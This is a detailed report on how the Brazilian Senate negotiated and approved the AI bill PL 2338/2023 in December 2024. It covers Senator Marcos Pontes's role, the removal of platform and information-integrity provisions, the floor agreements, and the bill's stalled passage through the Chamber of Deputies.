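# Marcos Pontes and the Brazilian Senate's approval of the AI bill PL 2338/2023 in December 2024

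## The bill, the committee and the people who negotiated it

On 10 December 2024 the Brazilian Senate approved PL (*projeto de lei*, or bill) 2338/2023, a general law on artificial intelligence, and sent it to the Chamber of Deputies, the lower house of Congress. Senator Marcos Pontes was vice-chair of the committee that prepared the text, but he missed the committee's vote on 5 December, and the full Senate then approved the bill without a roll call. He therefore has no recorded vote on the bill, and any account of his position has to rely on his amendments and public statements.

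### From the jurists' draft to the AI committee

Congress already had several AI bills before it when PL 2338/2023 was filed. The Chamber had passed PL 21/2020, a bill of principles and guidelines by the deputy Eduardo Bismarck, and senators had filed others since 2019. In March 2022 the Senate set up a commission of jurists to draft a text that could replace them. The jurists held 12 public hearings, and on 3 May 2023 Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, filed a bill based on their draft.

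That August the Senate joined the older bills to Pacheco's and sent them all to a new body, the Temporary Internal Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CTIA, or the AI committee). Pacheco said on 10 December 2024 that the committee had held 14 hearings, according to the floor transcript (Senado Federal, 2024). He was turning down a request for one more debate, so he had a reason to stress the number, but the bill's official log supports his count. The log, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023* (Senado Federal, 2023), lists ten hearings between 17 October and 1 November 2023, three at the start of July 2024 and a last one on 4 September. Chico Rodrigues, a committee member, later spoke of more than 80 public hearings, which presumably includes informal meetings. The committee invited a broad range of speakers. On 3 July 2024 alone it heard a government-relations manager from Google, a director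 of the banking federation, a professor of medicine and the singers Marisa Monte and Roberto Frejat.

### What the bill would do

The bill defines AI systems broadly. According to the Câmara dos Deputados' *Projeto de Lei sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil*, the term covers any machine-based system that infers from data how to produce results such as predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. The bill exempts private, non-commercial use by individuals, national defence, and research and development before a product reaches the market, but it does not exempt tests in real conditions.

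For everything else, duties grow with risk. The bill bans uses of "excessive risk", such as autonomous weapons that act without human intervention, an example given by the news site Congresso em Foco. High-risk systems are legal but carry heavier duties because they may seriously affect people's rights or safety. They include software that serves as a deciding factor in student admissions. A system on neither list has only a common minimum of obligations. Tools that assess how much debt a person can carry joined this last group in mid-2024, when the committee's rapporteur removed them from the high-risk list.

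Companies behind a high-risk system would have to guard against discriminatory bias, make its results explainable and keep automatic logs of its operation. They would also have to carry out an algorithmic impact assessment, which documents the system's risks to rights and the measures taken against them. Earlier drafts also required a preliminary assessment to determine the system's risk level, but by late November this step had become voluntary good practice. The change loosened the bill, since a company that skips the step may never notice that the heavier duties apply to it.

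Much of the argument over the high-risk list was about whether it should be open or closed. Under the bill, regulators can add new uses after weighing the probability and severity of harm. In an opinion article for the left-wing news site Brasil de Fato, researchers Jonas Valente and Helena Martins reported a push to close the list during the November negotiations. They argued that a closed list would have made the law outdated from the start. The rapporteur kept the list open, and later said that closing it would also have given companies with unforeseen risky uses an unfair advantage over companies whose uses were listed.

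The bill sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose systems, which can serve many different tasks, and generative ones, which produce text, images or sound. These duties apply only to systems that carry systemic risk, meaning harm on a scale well beyond a single user or application. Developers must write technical documentation and clear instructions so that the firms that build on, distribute or apply the system understand how it works. The July version also required developers to keep the documentation available to the data protection authority for five years.

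The bill would give some basic rights to everyone affected by an AI system, and more to people affected by a high-risk system, including rights to an explanation and to human supervision. Its copyright chapter would entitle artists, writers and journalists to know when developers use their works to train AI, and to be paid for that use. The chapter attracted the bill's most famous supporters, including the musicians Gilberto Gil, Caetano Veloso and Chico Buarque. Even some senators who wanted a lighter law did not object to the chapter's aim. Marcos Rogério, who negotiated for the opposition, objected only that such rules belong in the copyright statute, because two special laws on the same subject could conflict.

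The National System for AI Regulation and Governance (SIA), a network of existing public authorities, would enforce the law. Each sector's regulator would supervise AI in its own field. The data protection authority, ANPD, would coordinate the network and step in directly only where an economic activity has no regulator, which Brasil de Fato described as a residual role. The rapporteur argued that a single central agency could add bureaucracy without protecting rights any better. He admitted that the ANPD would need investment and restructuring to do the job.

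### The negotiators

Pacheco, of the Social Democratic Party (PSD) in Minas Gerais, was the bill's author and presided over the full Senate, which would vote on it. Carlos Viana, of the Podemos party in Minas Gerais, chaired the AI committee. Eduardo Gomes, a Liberal Party senator for Tocantins, was the committee's rapporteur, the member who writes the report and the proposed text that colleagues vote on. Randolfe Rodrigues, of the Workers' Party in Amapá, was the government's leader in Congress under President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva. Marcos Rogério, a Liberal Party senator for Rondônia, pressed the opposition's demands.

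Pontes was Brazil's first astronaut and served as science minister under President Jair Bolsonaro before becoming a Liberal Party senator for São Paulo. He was vice-chair and acted as chair during Viana's leave of between four and five months in the second half of 2024.

Gomes, Marcos Rogério and Pontes thus all belonged to Bolsonaro's party, which was in opposition. Gomes wrote the text and Marcos Rogério wanted passages cut from it, but in committee Marcos Rogério addressed Gomes as his leader. Gomes also had good relations with the government side, having held Rodrigues's post before him. Valente and Martins wrote of a "curious alliance" between Lula's government, which had quietly backed the bill, and a senator prominent in Bolsonaro's. Party membership is therefore a poor guide to what any of the three senators wanted from the bill.

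### How a bill moves through the Senate

Gomes rewrote Pacheco's entire bill as a *substitutivo*, a substitute text that replaces the original if senators approve it. The version he brought to the committee vote in December is Amendment 199.

After approving a text, a committee can ask the floor for urgency, which lets senators take up the bill without the usual waiting periods. On the floor, a party that accepts the text as a whole but dislikes one passage can file a separate-vote request (*destaque*), which requires senators to vote on that passage or on a single amendment separately. This makes compromise in committee easier, because members can let a text pass and settle their remaining disagreements on the floor.

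Senate votes are often symbolic. The presiding senator asks those in favour to remain as they are, pauses and announces the result. Opponents can have their dissent noted, but nobody formally records the votes, according to Congresso em Foco's *Senado aprova regulamentação das IAs; texto segue para a Câmara*. A senator who stays silent therefore counts as being in favour, whatever the reason.

### The failed votes of June and July 2024

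Gomes delivered his first full report on 7 June 2024. The committee scheduled it for 12 June but cancelled the meeting. On 18 June he presented a revised report, and two senators, Fabiano Contarato of the Workers' Party and Weverton, asked for time to study it. Viana gave all members that time. The committee also agreed that day to hold more hearings, as Pontes had asked.

After those hearings, Viana announced on 4 July that the committee would vote on Tuesday, 9 July. He hoped for a vote on the final text in the week of the 15th. Senators had by then proposed 129 amendments. In the transcript of that meeting, the Senado Federal's *20ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), Gomes sounds exasperated. He complained that people settled a point with him and at once reopened it, and he asked colleagues at least to move ahead on what they had already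 agreed. Anything else, he said, was stalling or "boycott". He also insisted that the bill was neither the separate fake news proposal nor a reform of the electoral code, which suggests how much suspicion about online speech the bill had already attracted. Pontes, at the same meeting, wanted more time for the ideas to settle.

The committee postponed the vote planned for 9 July after Marcos Rogério filed separate requests that day to postpone the debate and the vote. Brasil de Fato attributes the decision to Viana. The committee held one more hearing, on self-regulation, in September and did not meet again until 28 November.

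Accounts of who obstructed the bill largely agree. Congresso em Foco points to manufacturers and other businesses that feared excessive regulation, to the large technology companies, and to resistance against liability for content. The Brasil de Fato report names the National Confederation of Industry (CNI), Google and Meta. Valente and Martins add the political right. They say the CNI also wanted the protections for workers removed, while platforms and Bolsonaro's allies targeted duties concerning content that automated systems recommend. Both writers belong to Diracom, which campaigns for communication rights, and they wanted a stricter law, so their account of the lobbying comes from one side of the dispute. But Gomes, from the opposite political camp, had also singled out the CNI on 4 July as a party with which the committee still needed an agreement. He had some sympathy for its concern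 with industrial development, and said Brazilian factories had become assemblers of foreign parts because there was no policy to support industry.

Valente and Martins also reported that in November the ministries responsible for the economy and industry joined the talks and the government began to favour more exceptions. Their article is this report's only source for that shift, though the bill text that followed is consistent with it.

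Gomes read that text to the committee on 28 November, 470 days after the committee had begun work. In the Senado Federal's *23ª Reunião da Comissão Temporária Interna sobre Inteligência Artificial no Brasil* (2024), he counted one preliminary text, four reports, five extensions of the committee's term and 149 amendments up to that point. Several changes responded to business complaints. He widened the exemption for research and testing, offered simplified rules for projects of public interest, and dropped large-scale use as a criterion of high risk, arguing that most AI systems train on large volumes of data anyway. The text also left out most of the rules to protect workers, according to Valente and Martins, including measures against mass dismissals and a guarantee of human review when automated decisions affect employees.

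Civil-society groups disagreed more about whether the resulting bill was still worth having than about the direction of these changes. André Fernandes, who directs a technology-law institute in Recife and belongs to the digital-rights coalition Coalizão Direitos na Rede, told Brasil de Fato that the remaining controls were only "partially sufficient", because much of what had been binding was now just good practice. He also wanted facial recognition allowed only with a judge's authorisation.

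Data Privacy Brasil, a research and advocacy organisation, backed the text despite the retreat on labour. Gomes had thanked its founding director, Bruno Bioni, for his work with the jurists' commission. The organisation's *Nota pública sobre votação do projeto de lei de Inteligência Artificial* (2024), dated 3 December, warned that industry was still trying to delete the copyright chapter, exempt more stages of development, and remove the rule on recommendation algorithms. The last of these warnings proved accurate within two days, when the rapporteur took internet platforms off the high-risk list.

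On 28 November that entry was still in place. Viana told members that they could no longer ask for time to study the report, kept amendments open until Monday 2 December, and scheduled the committee's vote for 3 December.

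## The agreement that removed platforms and information-integrity duties

Gomes presented another revision on 3 December, after senators had filed 49 more amendments since the reading of 28 November. The committee did not vote that day and took up the revision two days later. It gave the opposition most of what it wanted on online speech. Gomes removed internet platforms from the high-risk list and deleted two provisions on information integrity, the bill's term for an information environment that supplies reliable, diverse, accurate and timely information. The government side kept information integrity as a founding principle of the law, and Marcos Rogério did not press his amendment on copyright.

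None of the deleted provisions came from Pacheco's original bill. In AGORA's English copy of that bill, *Brazil Federal Senate Bill of Law No. 2338, of 2023* (2023), none of the 14 entries on the high-risk list covers platforms, and information integrity is not among the criteria for adding entries. But the Senate's text was still weaker on platforms than Pacheco's. The 2023 bill let the authority add a system because it worked on a large scale or because it could harm the exercise of rights and freedoms, and a social network's feed could plausibly have met both criteria. By December 2024 the bill no longer included the scale criterion, and its rights criterion covered only unlawful or abusive effects on access to public or essential services.

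### The text before and after 5 December

Gomes read out the changes and his reasons at the start of the meeting. The table draws on the transcript (Senado Federal, *Notas Taquigráficas*, 2024) and, for the articles that stayed in the bill, on the text the Senate approved five days later (National Congress of Brazil, 2024).

| Provision | Before | After | Amendment and author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 14, high-risk list | Covers AI systems of internet applications | No entry for them | 153, Marcos Rogério; 165, Mecias de Jesus; 183, Izalci Lucas |
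| Art. 15, criteria for adding high-risk uses | Include risk to information integrity, free expression, the democratic process and political pluralism | No such criterion | 153, Marcos Rogério |
| Art. 31, duty before commercial release | Developers must identify, analyse and mitigate foreseeable risks, including those to information integrity | No such duty | Deleted along with the art. 15 criterion, for the same reasons |
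| Art. 2, founding principles | Include information integrity | Unchanged | None |
| Art. 4, definitions | Define information integrity | Unchanged | None |
| Art. 42, serious incidents | Companies report serious violations of information integrity, among other harms | Unchanged | Gomes rejected 154, on a similar theme |
| Art. 77 | Did not exist | Guards against readings that restrict free expression | 157, Marcos Rogério |
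| Art. 78 | Did not exist | The SIA periodically studies whether the law needs updating | 149, Nelsinho Trad; 158, Marcos Rogério |

Pontes, who was absent that day, wrote none of these amendments. Gomes accepted amendment 157 in full and 153 in part. The official record is unclear on the other two. Senado Federal's *Resultado da 24ª Reunião da CTIA* (2024) lists 165 as partly accepted and 183 as both fully and partly accepted. This does not change the result, since all three amendments on art. 14 led to the removal of the platform entry.

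In the transcript, Gomes lists item X of art. 15 among his deletions, but item X of the approved text is a criterion that protects children and adolescents. Presumably the later items moved up when the item on information integrity was deleted.

The scope of the platform entry is less clear than the table suggests. On 5 December, Nucleo's *In Brazil, Proposed AI Regulation Might Compromise Fight Against Child Abuse Material* (2024) described it as classing all AI applications on the internet as high-risk. Six days later, the same news site gave a narrower account in Pulitzer Center's *How Conflicts Between the Executive and Big Techs Shaped Brazil's AI Regulation* (2024). In that account, the entry covered systems for the curation, diffusion, recommendation and automated distribution of content, which in practice meant the algorithms of companies such as YouTube, X, TikTok and Meta. The second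 description is more specific and fits better with the amendments senators filed.

According to the text quoted in a report by the public news agency Agência Brasil, which Brasil de Fato republished, Art. 31 required developers to mitigate risks to fundamental rights and the environment, as well as to information integrity, free expression and access to information. Gomes justified the deletion as necessary to protect free expression, which explains why he might cut some of those words but not why he cut the whole article.

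Art. 77, the more important of the two additions, came from an amendment by Rogério (2024), *Emenda ao PL 2338/2023*. The amendment allows only specific legislation to regulate aspects of the circulation of online content that could affect free expression, including the use of AI to moderate and recommend content. Rogério based the rule on the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which Brazil has incorporated into its law. Under the test he took from it, a restriction on expression must be based on a clear statute, pursue a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate. He concluded from the first requirement that a regulator cannot impose such restrictions through its own rules. Nucleo reported that Gomes had rejected this amendment, but the transcript shows him accepting it.

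Art. 78 resulted from a smaller compromise. Nelsinho Trad wanted rules on interactive AI, but Gomes thought the subject needed more hearings and offered periodic studies by the SIA instead.

### A recommendation algorithm under both texts

If a social network builds and runs the software that orders the posts each user sees, it is both the developer and the "applicator" under the bill. The applicator is the party that uses a system in its own name.

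With the platform entry in place, this software is high-risk because it is on the list. The company must carry out an algorithmic impact assessment before launch, keep it up to date while the system runs, and publish the conclusions, apart from trade secrets. It must also test the system for reliability and safety, record how it operates, act against discriminatory bias and provide for human supervision. A user whose posts the algorithm repeatedly ranks low, for example, would have the right to ask for an explanation, contest the result and request human review.

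Without the entry, all of this falls away unless a regulator classifies the system as high-risk by another route. The preliminary assessment that might reveal a high risk is voluntary. What remains is a thinner set of rules that apply whatever the level of risk:

- Under art. 5, users must be able to learn that they are dealing with an automated system. They also keep their rights to privacy, to protection from unlawful discrimination and to the correction of discriminatory bias.
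- Art. 13 bans systems whose purpose is to induce people to behave in ways that harm health, safety or fundamental rights. It also bans systems meant to exploit people's vulnerabilities, if the aim or the effect is to induce such behaviour. A feed built to exploit the vulnerabilities of teenagers could fall under this second ban even if the company never intended any harm. The hard part would be to prove that the company meant to exploit them, and not just to hold users' attention.
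- Art. 42 requires the company to report serious incidents, including serious violations of information integrity and of the democratic process. But the duty begins only once the authority has set a deadline and criteria of severity.
- The ordinary rules on civil liability apply, and a judge must reverse the burden of proof where the way the system works makes it excessively hard for the victim to prove the case.

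A regulator might also try to return the algorithm to the high-risk list. Art. 15 still allows new uses to be classified as high-risk where a system poses significant risks to physical, mental or social health, significantly affects a vulnerable group, or may harm children's development. These criteria could support a decent case against an addictive feed. The regulator would first have to allow public participation, analyse the regulatory impact and hear the affected industry. Gomes also tightened the regulator's duty to give reasons, at the request of Mecias de Jesus. If no sectoral regulator covers social networks, the data protection authority takes on this role.

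Art. 77 could prevent regulators from adding recommendation systems to the high-risk list. If only specific legislation may regulate the use of AI to recommend content, a platform will argue that no authority can list such a system by regulation, whatever the criterion. According to the Pulitzer Center report, Reporters Without Borders, a press-freedom organisation, said the change excluded these systems from the law's scope. A narrower reading is possible, since the amendment concerns rules that may affect free expression, and a duty to correct racial bias or protect personal data need not affect it. A court would probably have to settle the point. The new article may well matter more to the platforms than the deleted entry, because without the article regulators could have made up for the deletion.

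The deletion of art. 31 changes little in this example. Gomes described the article as a rule on generative AI, and this software only ranks other people's posts. The deletion matters more for a chatbot that answers questions about an election. Its developer must still carry out a preliminary assessment, which art. 29 makes compulsory for general-purpose and generative systems. If the system carries systemic risk, the developer must also document its tests for foreseeable risks and any risks it could not remove. But no article now lists false or unreliable information as a risk to reduce before the chatbot goes on sale.

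### The argument over who decides what is reliable

Marcos Rogério told the committee that the concept of integrity was relative and left room for every kind of control. He asked who would have the power to say what is reliable, precise or consistent. He feared a "ministry of truth" and said the executive had already created something similar by assigning a government body to judge what is disinformation. He accepted that accuracy is a fair technical concern but objected to officials judging content. He said only elected representatives could legitimately set rules here. He had in mind the Supreme Court, which was hearing a case that week on Brazil's framework law for the internet. Amendment 157 follows directly from this view.

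In his speech, he read out a passage as an example of the danger and then said it was gone from the text. But the passage is the wording of the founding principle in art. 2, which Gomes had kept. He may have misread the new draft, or he may have meant the provisions that gave the principle practical effect. His question applies to those provisions, because a principle guides the reading of other rules, and nobody has to decide what is reliable until one of those rules requires it.

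Humberto Costa, a Workers' Party senator for Pernambuco, had spoken earlier and called the disagreement artificial. He said the committee was discussing the makers of AI, who gather information and turn it into a product, and not fake news or the people who spread it. He gave the example of someone who asks an AI system for an article and receives one full of unreliable information. He argued that the producer is at fault, and that a customer who has paid should at least have a guarantee of reliable information.

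This is a good defence of art. 31, which bound developers and did not cover users' posts. It is a weaker defence of the platform entry, because a recommendation algorithm distributes what other people have written, and a duty to manage the risks of distribution can affect whose posts spread. Costa's allies also did not keep to his distinction. Randolfe Rodrigues praised the principle as a weapon against deepfakes and the spread of lies. Just before the vote, Viana declared that only those who manipulate fake news fail to defend information integrity, which would not have reassured a senator worried about a ministry of truth.

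Bia Barbosa of Reporters Without Borders told Nucleo, in the Pulitzer Center report, that information integrity was meant to make systems more reliable, not to make platforms moderate individual pieces of content. The deleted provisions partly support her. Art. 31 called for a process of finding and reducing risks, and art. 15 would have let regulators classify kinds of systems, so neither required decisions about individual posts. João Brant, the government's secretary for digital policies, later made the broader case that information integrity protects free expression. In *PL 2338/2023 Desafios para a integridade da informação*, he pointed out that the United Nations, the G20 and the OECD all use the concept.

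Although the term is used internationally, Rafael Zanatta, a director of Data Privacy Brasil, told Nucleo that the concept was new and that specialists had no uniform understanding of it. His organization had backed the November text, so his comment is perhaps the best evidence for Marcos Rogério's complaint about vagueness. But it is a reason to tighten the definition at least as much as to delete it.

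Gomes made a similar complaint about the platform entry, which he called excessively generic. He said technical imprecision could have unwelcome effects on important sectors, including some tied to fundamental rights such as free expression. If Nucleo's first description was right, the complaint was reasonable. But imprecision alone does not explain why he dropped the entry instead of rewriting it, because he had other wording available. He rejected Amendments 177 and 179, which proposed to keep or alter the entry. He also rejected Amendment 189, which would have covered large-scale distribution and amplification of content only on services that minors can access or that affect their rights. He replied that art. 13 already protected minors, but that article's protection is far narrower than the amendment's. It bans systems meant to produce or spread child sexual abuse material.

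Political pressure explains more of the deletions. André Fernandes of Coalizão Direitos na Rede told Agência Brasil, in a report republished by Brasil de Fato, that they were necessary to move the bill forward because the rapporteur's pro-Bolsonaro base was pressing for them. Tech Policy Press' *Brazil's AI Law Faces Uncertain Future as Big Tech Warms to Trump* attributes the removal of social media algorithms to lobbying by the technology industry. The evidence for the companies' role is mostly testimony. Senate sources told Nucleo it was "common knowledge" that technology firms drafted amendments for senators. When Nucleo's reporters asked for the list of visitors to the Senate on 3 to 5 December, the Senate refused, citing data protection law. The public record shows which senators signed the amendments but not who wrote the first drafts.

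Accounts of how much the government side had given up also differed. Randolfe said that the rapporteur had cut one "somewhat confusing" provision to build unity and that the principle of information integrity was unharmed. This understates the change, since Gomes had removed a criterion, an article and an entry on the high-risk list. Fernandes thought that the change diluted the bill further but might have little effect in the end because the principle remained. Whether he is right depends on how regulators and courts use art. 2, which they can rely on when they interpret other duties. The duty to report serious incidents also still mentions information integrity. However, neither provision requires a developer to do anything specific before releasing a product.

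### The committee's vote

Both sides treated the deal as temporary. Randolfe told the committee that he would take Amendments 153 and 157 back to the floor, and Marcos Rogério said he expected this. Rogério Carvalho, a Workers' Party senator for Sergipe, spoke of "a great agreement" to vote in committee and leave the remaining differences for later. Costa said the report was what they had been able to build at that moment.

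After little more than an hour of speeches, Viana announced that the vote would be symbolic because there was consensus. He then declared the report approved, to applause. The transcript records no dissent. With the same vote, the committee set aside the seven other AI bills being considered jointly with PL 2338/2023. It then approved two urgency requests, one each from Randolfe and Rogério Carvalho, and sent Amendment 199 to the full Senate.

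## The floor vote of 10 December and the bill's course in the Chamber of Deputies

Pacheco had hoped to pass the bill on 5 December, the same day the committee approved it. When he announced it on the floor, senators from several parties asked him to wait, according to the transcript in Senado Federal's *174ª Sessão Deliberativa Extraordinária* (2024). Most of them had not sat on the committee. Jorge Seif of the Liberal Party said negotiators had changed the text that morning and he needed to read it before voting. Plínio Valério noted that only 51 senators had registered as present, which he thought was too few for a law that would affect millions of people.

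Randolfe Rodrigues suspected that those calling for delay really wanted no regulation at all. Humberto Costa also thought the bill was ready. As a compromise, Pacheco proposed voting on urgency that day and on the bill itself the following Tuesday, 10 December, and Gomes accepted. Gomes said both camps had reached the floor "sufficiently" annoyed, which he took as a good sign. He also complained that about 70% of his colleagues had misunderstood the bill or passed on wrong information about it since the day before.

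The Senate approved the two urgency requests by symbolic vote. Eduardo Girão, a senator for Ceará from the small free-market party Novo, had his opposition recorded. He argued that the Senate's rules call for a vote at the second ordinary session after urgency is approved, which meant Wednesday at the earliest. Pacheco replied that senators often shortened this interval by agreement, including for bills that Girão had wanted. He did not object to Wednesday, but expected to need that day for the tax reform.

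The opposition used the delay to prepare. Rogerio Marinho, a Liberal Party leader, promised his colleagues a technical note on what had changed. He also said he would ask Jaques Wagner, the government's leader in the Senate, for a procedural deal to make the vote easier.

### Girão's request and Pacheco's refusal

On 10 December Girão asked the Senate to delay the vote by a week, to the following Tuesday, and to hold a themed debate, a floor session with invited speakers, the day before. He said he had enough signatures and read out 11 organisations to invite. They included associations of data-centre operators and software companies, the industry confederation CNI and two agribusiness groups, but no artists' or digital-rights organisation.

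Pacheco turned him down. He cited the hearings held by the jurists and the committee, as well as a themed debate on AI on the Senate floor in June. He added that any senator could have attended the committee's meetings, and that he had put off the vote the week before partly because Girão had asked him to. He considered the subject fully mature, according to Senado Federal's *179ª Sessão Deliberativa Ordinária* (2024). Gomes, who was more conciliatory, said the committee had already heard the organisations on Girão's list several times, and that Congress could still hear them again before the final vote.

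### The floor amendments

Senators had filed 45 new amendments, numbered 200 to 244. One senator withdrew his 14, and Gomes recommended rejecting the other 31. The table shows the main ones.

| Amendment | Proposal | Gomes's reason for rejecting it |
|---|---|---|
| 201 | Delete every mention of information integrity | The committee had already decided to keep the principle and the definition |
| 217 | Put internet platforms back on the high-risk list | The committee had debated the entry and removed it as too generic |
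| 218 | Restore the deleted provisions on information integrity | Same settlement as for 201 |
| 200, 219, 220, 221, 225, 229 | Change or delete copyright rules | The committee had already balanced the interests involved |
| 216 | Guarantee human review when automated decisions punish or dismiss workers | The text offers minimum guarantees, and the executive should develop the policy |
| 230 | Delete the whole chapter on the rights of affected people | The committee had already cut these rights back, mostly to high-risk systems |
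| 231 | Exempt internal business systems that pose no risk and do not interact with people | Every AI system affects people at least indirectly, and low-risk systems carry few duties anyway |
| 239, 244 | Limit the coordinating authority's powers | Sectors without a regulator of their own would have no supervisor |
| 240, 243 | Add rules on systems that endanger minors or produce explicit content without consent | Arts. 13 to 16 already deal with the subject |
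| 241 | Limit the duties for general-purpose and generative systems to high-risk ones | The text already confines them to systems with systemic risk |

Gomes cited the committee's agreement of 5 December in rejecting both Amendment 201 and Amendment 218, so the left could not restore what it had given up and the right could not remove what remained. He treated the other amendments similarly, often listing earlier ones on the same point that the committee had rejected. The others included Amendment 235, which would have replaced the whole bill with a text of only 16 articles.

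Gomes also corrected the committee's records to show amendments 165 and 183, which had helped to remove the platform entry, as fully accepted.

### The second agreement

A rapporteur's advice does not bind the floor, and three requests for separate votes remained. If one had succeeded, other parties might have pressed their own. The Liberal Party's request concerned copyright (Amendment 229), the Workers' Party's concerned children (Amendment 243), and that of the Progressistas, a centre-right party, concerned the criteria for high risk and the powers of the coordinating authority (Amendment 239).

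All three parties withdrew them. Gomes described this as part of the agreement that had come with the postponement. He argued that nobody would lose by it, because the Chamber could improve the text and the Senate would discuss it again in the first half of 2025.

Copyright was probably the hardest point. Musicians including Marina Sena and Paula Fernandes watched from the gallery, as did the producer Paula Lavigne. Humberto Costa reminded his colleagues that the rules would also cover gospel singers, country musicians and people who write for particular audiences, groups that many senators had close ties to. Carlos Portinho, the Liberal Party's leader, then asked Gomes whether every party was withdrawing its requests. Gomes confirmed that they were, and Portinho withdrew his party's.

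Rogério Carvalho of the Workers' Party proposed Amendment 243. On 5 December he had also asked Gomes from the floor to include a limited high-risk entry for services used by minors, which Gomes had already rejected in committee. The amendment had support well beyond the left, including from Damares Alves, a conservative senator who had been Bolsonaro's minister for human rights. She said its supporters had come under heavy pressure that day, but did not say from whom. She accepted the amendment's withdrawal because a separate bill on protecting children online, PL 2628/2022, was already before the Chamber.

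The agreement favoured those who were content with the committee's text. Artists kept the copyright chapter, and the opposition kept the cuts to the provisions on information integrity. The Workers' Party gave up its last chance in the Senate to restore even a limited rule on platforms. Costa said he would have liked social networks on the high-risk list and human review of dismissals, but he voted for the bill as the best the Senate could produce at the time.

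It also meant that senators never voted separately on any of these questions. The remaining amendments lapsed when the Senate approved the substitute text. Senators who wanted platforms back on the list and senators who wanted everything about information integrity removed could let the same text pass without putting their disagreement on record.

### Amin's objection and the change to art. 44

The Progressistas obtained something in return. Esperidião Amin, their senator for Santa Catarina, argued that Congress could not create the SIA, the network of authorities that would apply the law, on its own initiative. He cited art. 84 of the Constitution, which lists the president's powers, and said that only the president may propose new public bodies. He said he had learned this when senators discussed whether to set up a cyber-defence agency. A bill written by a senator might therefore be open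 to challenge on this point.

Gomes met the objection by changing a few words in Art. 44. The article had established the SIA, and it now authorised the executive to do so. According to Amin, the government could then establish the SIA through a bill or a provisional measure, which is a presidential decree that takes effect at once but needs the approval of Congress.

The bill relies on the SIA to coordinate the existing regulators and keep the rules up to date. With this change, a government that disliked the law, or had no money for it, could choose not to set up the SIA without breaking art. 44. Companies would still have duties, but supervision could well be patchy.

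Amin also had a political worry, joking that in the SIA he had seen Orwell's Big Brother being born, "naked, toothless". He therefore also wanted a list of uses that do not count as high-risk, such as narrow procedural tasks, preparatory work for an assessment, or improving work a person has already done. He offered these as suggestions that the executive could accept or reject. Gomes said he accepted them and would add them to the text, but at the vote the presiding senator announced only the change to art. 44.

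### Girão's case against the bill

Girão gave the only full speech against the text. He objected first to the haste. The committee had approved the bill on a Thursday, and specialists had since contacted him about problems. He said senators had not yet seen the final wording with that day's changes, which was true, since Gomes was still agreeing to changes during the debate.

His second complaint was that the definition of high risk was so vague that it might let the government intervene in online content, and he spoke of "disguised censorship". He also feared that the executive could make rules without Congress's approval. His third complaint was economic. He said the copyright rules would be the most restrictive of any such law, that developers could not realistically identify everything they had used for training, and that the bill would ban mining public data. He also said that start-ups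 would face complex bureaucracy and that investors would go to countries with friendlier laws.

Viana replied that not one line of the bill threatened free expression. He recalled suspending a committee session so that Gomes could take out the passages on social networks, because he agreed with the senators who objected to them. He said the bill places responsibility on the people who create AI systems and leaves users free to post what they like. He then said that AI systems can detect and remove posts that encourage teenagers to kill themselves, and asked why the law should not oblige their creators to do this. Many people would welcome such a duty, but the example did not help his argument, because a duty to remove content is exactly what Girão feared.

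After the vote, Alessandro Vieira, a senator for Sergipe from the centrist party MDB, said that fear, doubt and censorship had nothing to do with the approved text and came from unfamiliarity with the technology. He expected Congress to revise the law soon and saw no shame in that, since it also revises the law on homicide from time to time. He argued that judges cannot refuse to decide a case because no statute covers it, so the courts will write the rules if Congress does not. He said senators who complain about judicial power should therefore have the courage to legislate.

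Viana and Vieira had the stronger argument on censorship, because the committee's deletions and the new art. 77 left regulators with much less power over online speech than the November version would have given them. Girão's worry about vagueness had some basis, since regulators could still add uses to the high-risk list.

They did much less to answer his economic argument. Vieira asserted that the bill would not restrict innovation, and Viana said nothing specific about training data. Izalci Lucas of the Liberal Party supported the bill but shared part of Girão's concern. He said Brazil would have serious trouble keeping its databases up to date if developers had to pay retroactively for works they had already used.

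Some of the bill's supporters also seem to have misread it. Eliziane Gama, of Pacheco's party, praised the text for requiring human review when technology affects workers' rights. But Gomes had just recommended rejecting Amendment 216, which would have guaranteed human review of punishments and dismissals.

### The vote

Pacheco had left the chair during Girão's speech, and Weverton, the Senate's second secretary, ran the vote. He closed the debate while several senators were still waiting to speak and put Amendment 199, with the new wording of art. 44, to a symbolic vote. He named three opponents: Girão, Cleitinho of Minas Gerais, and Hamilton Mourão, Bolsonaro's former vice-president. Neither Cleitinho nor Mourão had spoken in the debate.

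A substitute text goes through a supplementary round after its first approval. Nobody proposed further amendments, so the Senate adopted the text definitively without another vote, and Weverton sent the bill to the Chamber.

Magno Malta of the Liberal Party then also asked for his vote against the bill to be recorded. He saw merit in the bill but distrusted the SIA because, in his experience, Brazil's existing agencies do not supervise as they are meant to. Pontes, who had been on the list of speakers, also spoke only after the vote.

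The record therefore shows four opponents in a Senate of 81 members, but the other 77 did not necessarily support the bill. Only 42 to 45 senators voted in each of four roll calls on ambassadors earlier in the same session. More may have arrived later, but the symbolic vote does not show how many were present. The record shows only that the bill had a comfortable majority among the senators who made their views known.

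### What the Chamber can do

A bill that starts in one house of Congress needs review by the other. If the Chamber approves the Senate's text unchanged, the bill goes to the president, who can sign or veto it. If the Chamber rejects the bill, it is shelved. If the Chamber amends it, the changes return to the Senate, which can accept them or restore its own wording.

The December agreements were possible because the bill would return to the Senate if the Chamber changed it. Marcos Rogério had reminded the floor of this on 5 December. Gomes repeated it five days later and promised to try to win over the bill's opponents in the meantime. He thanked the deputies Eduardo Bismarck and Luísa Canziani for their work on AI and said that the Chamber was now responsible for improving the text. Weverton expected Congress to finish the law in 2025.

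There were already reasons for doubt. Earlier that afternoon, Cleitinho had complained about how long the Chamber takes to consider bills from the Senate. Vieira urged the deputies to end their "inertia" over the bill on children.

### The Chamber's delays

Gomes had expected the bill to return in the first half of 2025, but the Chamber still had not voted on it in June 2026, 18 months after the Senate. On 7 June, *IA, maioridade penal e Banco Central estarão no centro da agenda* (Sobreira, 2026) listed AI among the main subjects for the coming week in Congress. Two days later Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, ruled out a vote that week.

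Motta said he postponed the vote because the deputies were still working on their text and he wanted talks with the Senate first, as Lins (2026) reported in *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado*. Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana* identifies the unfinished text as the report of Aguinaldo Ribeiro, a Progressistas deputy for Paraíba and the bill's rapporteur in the Chamber.

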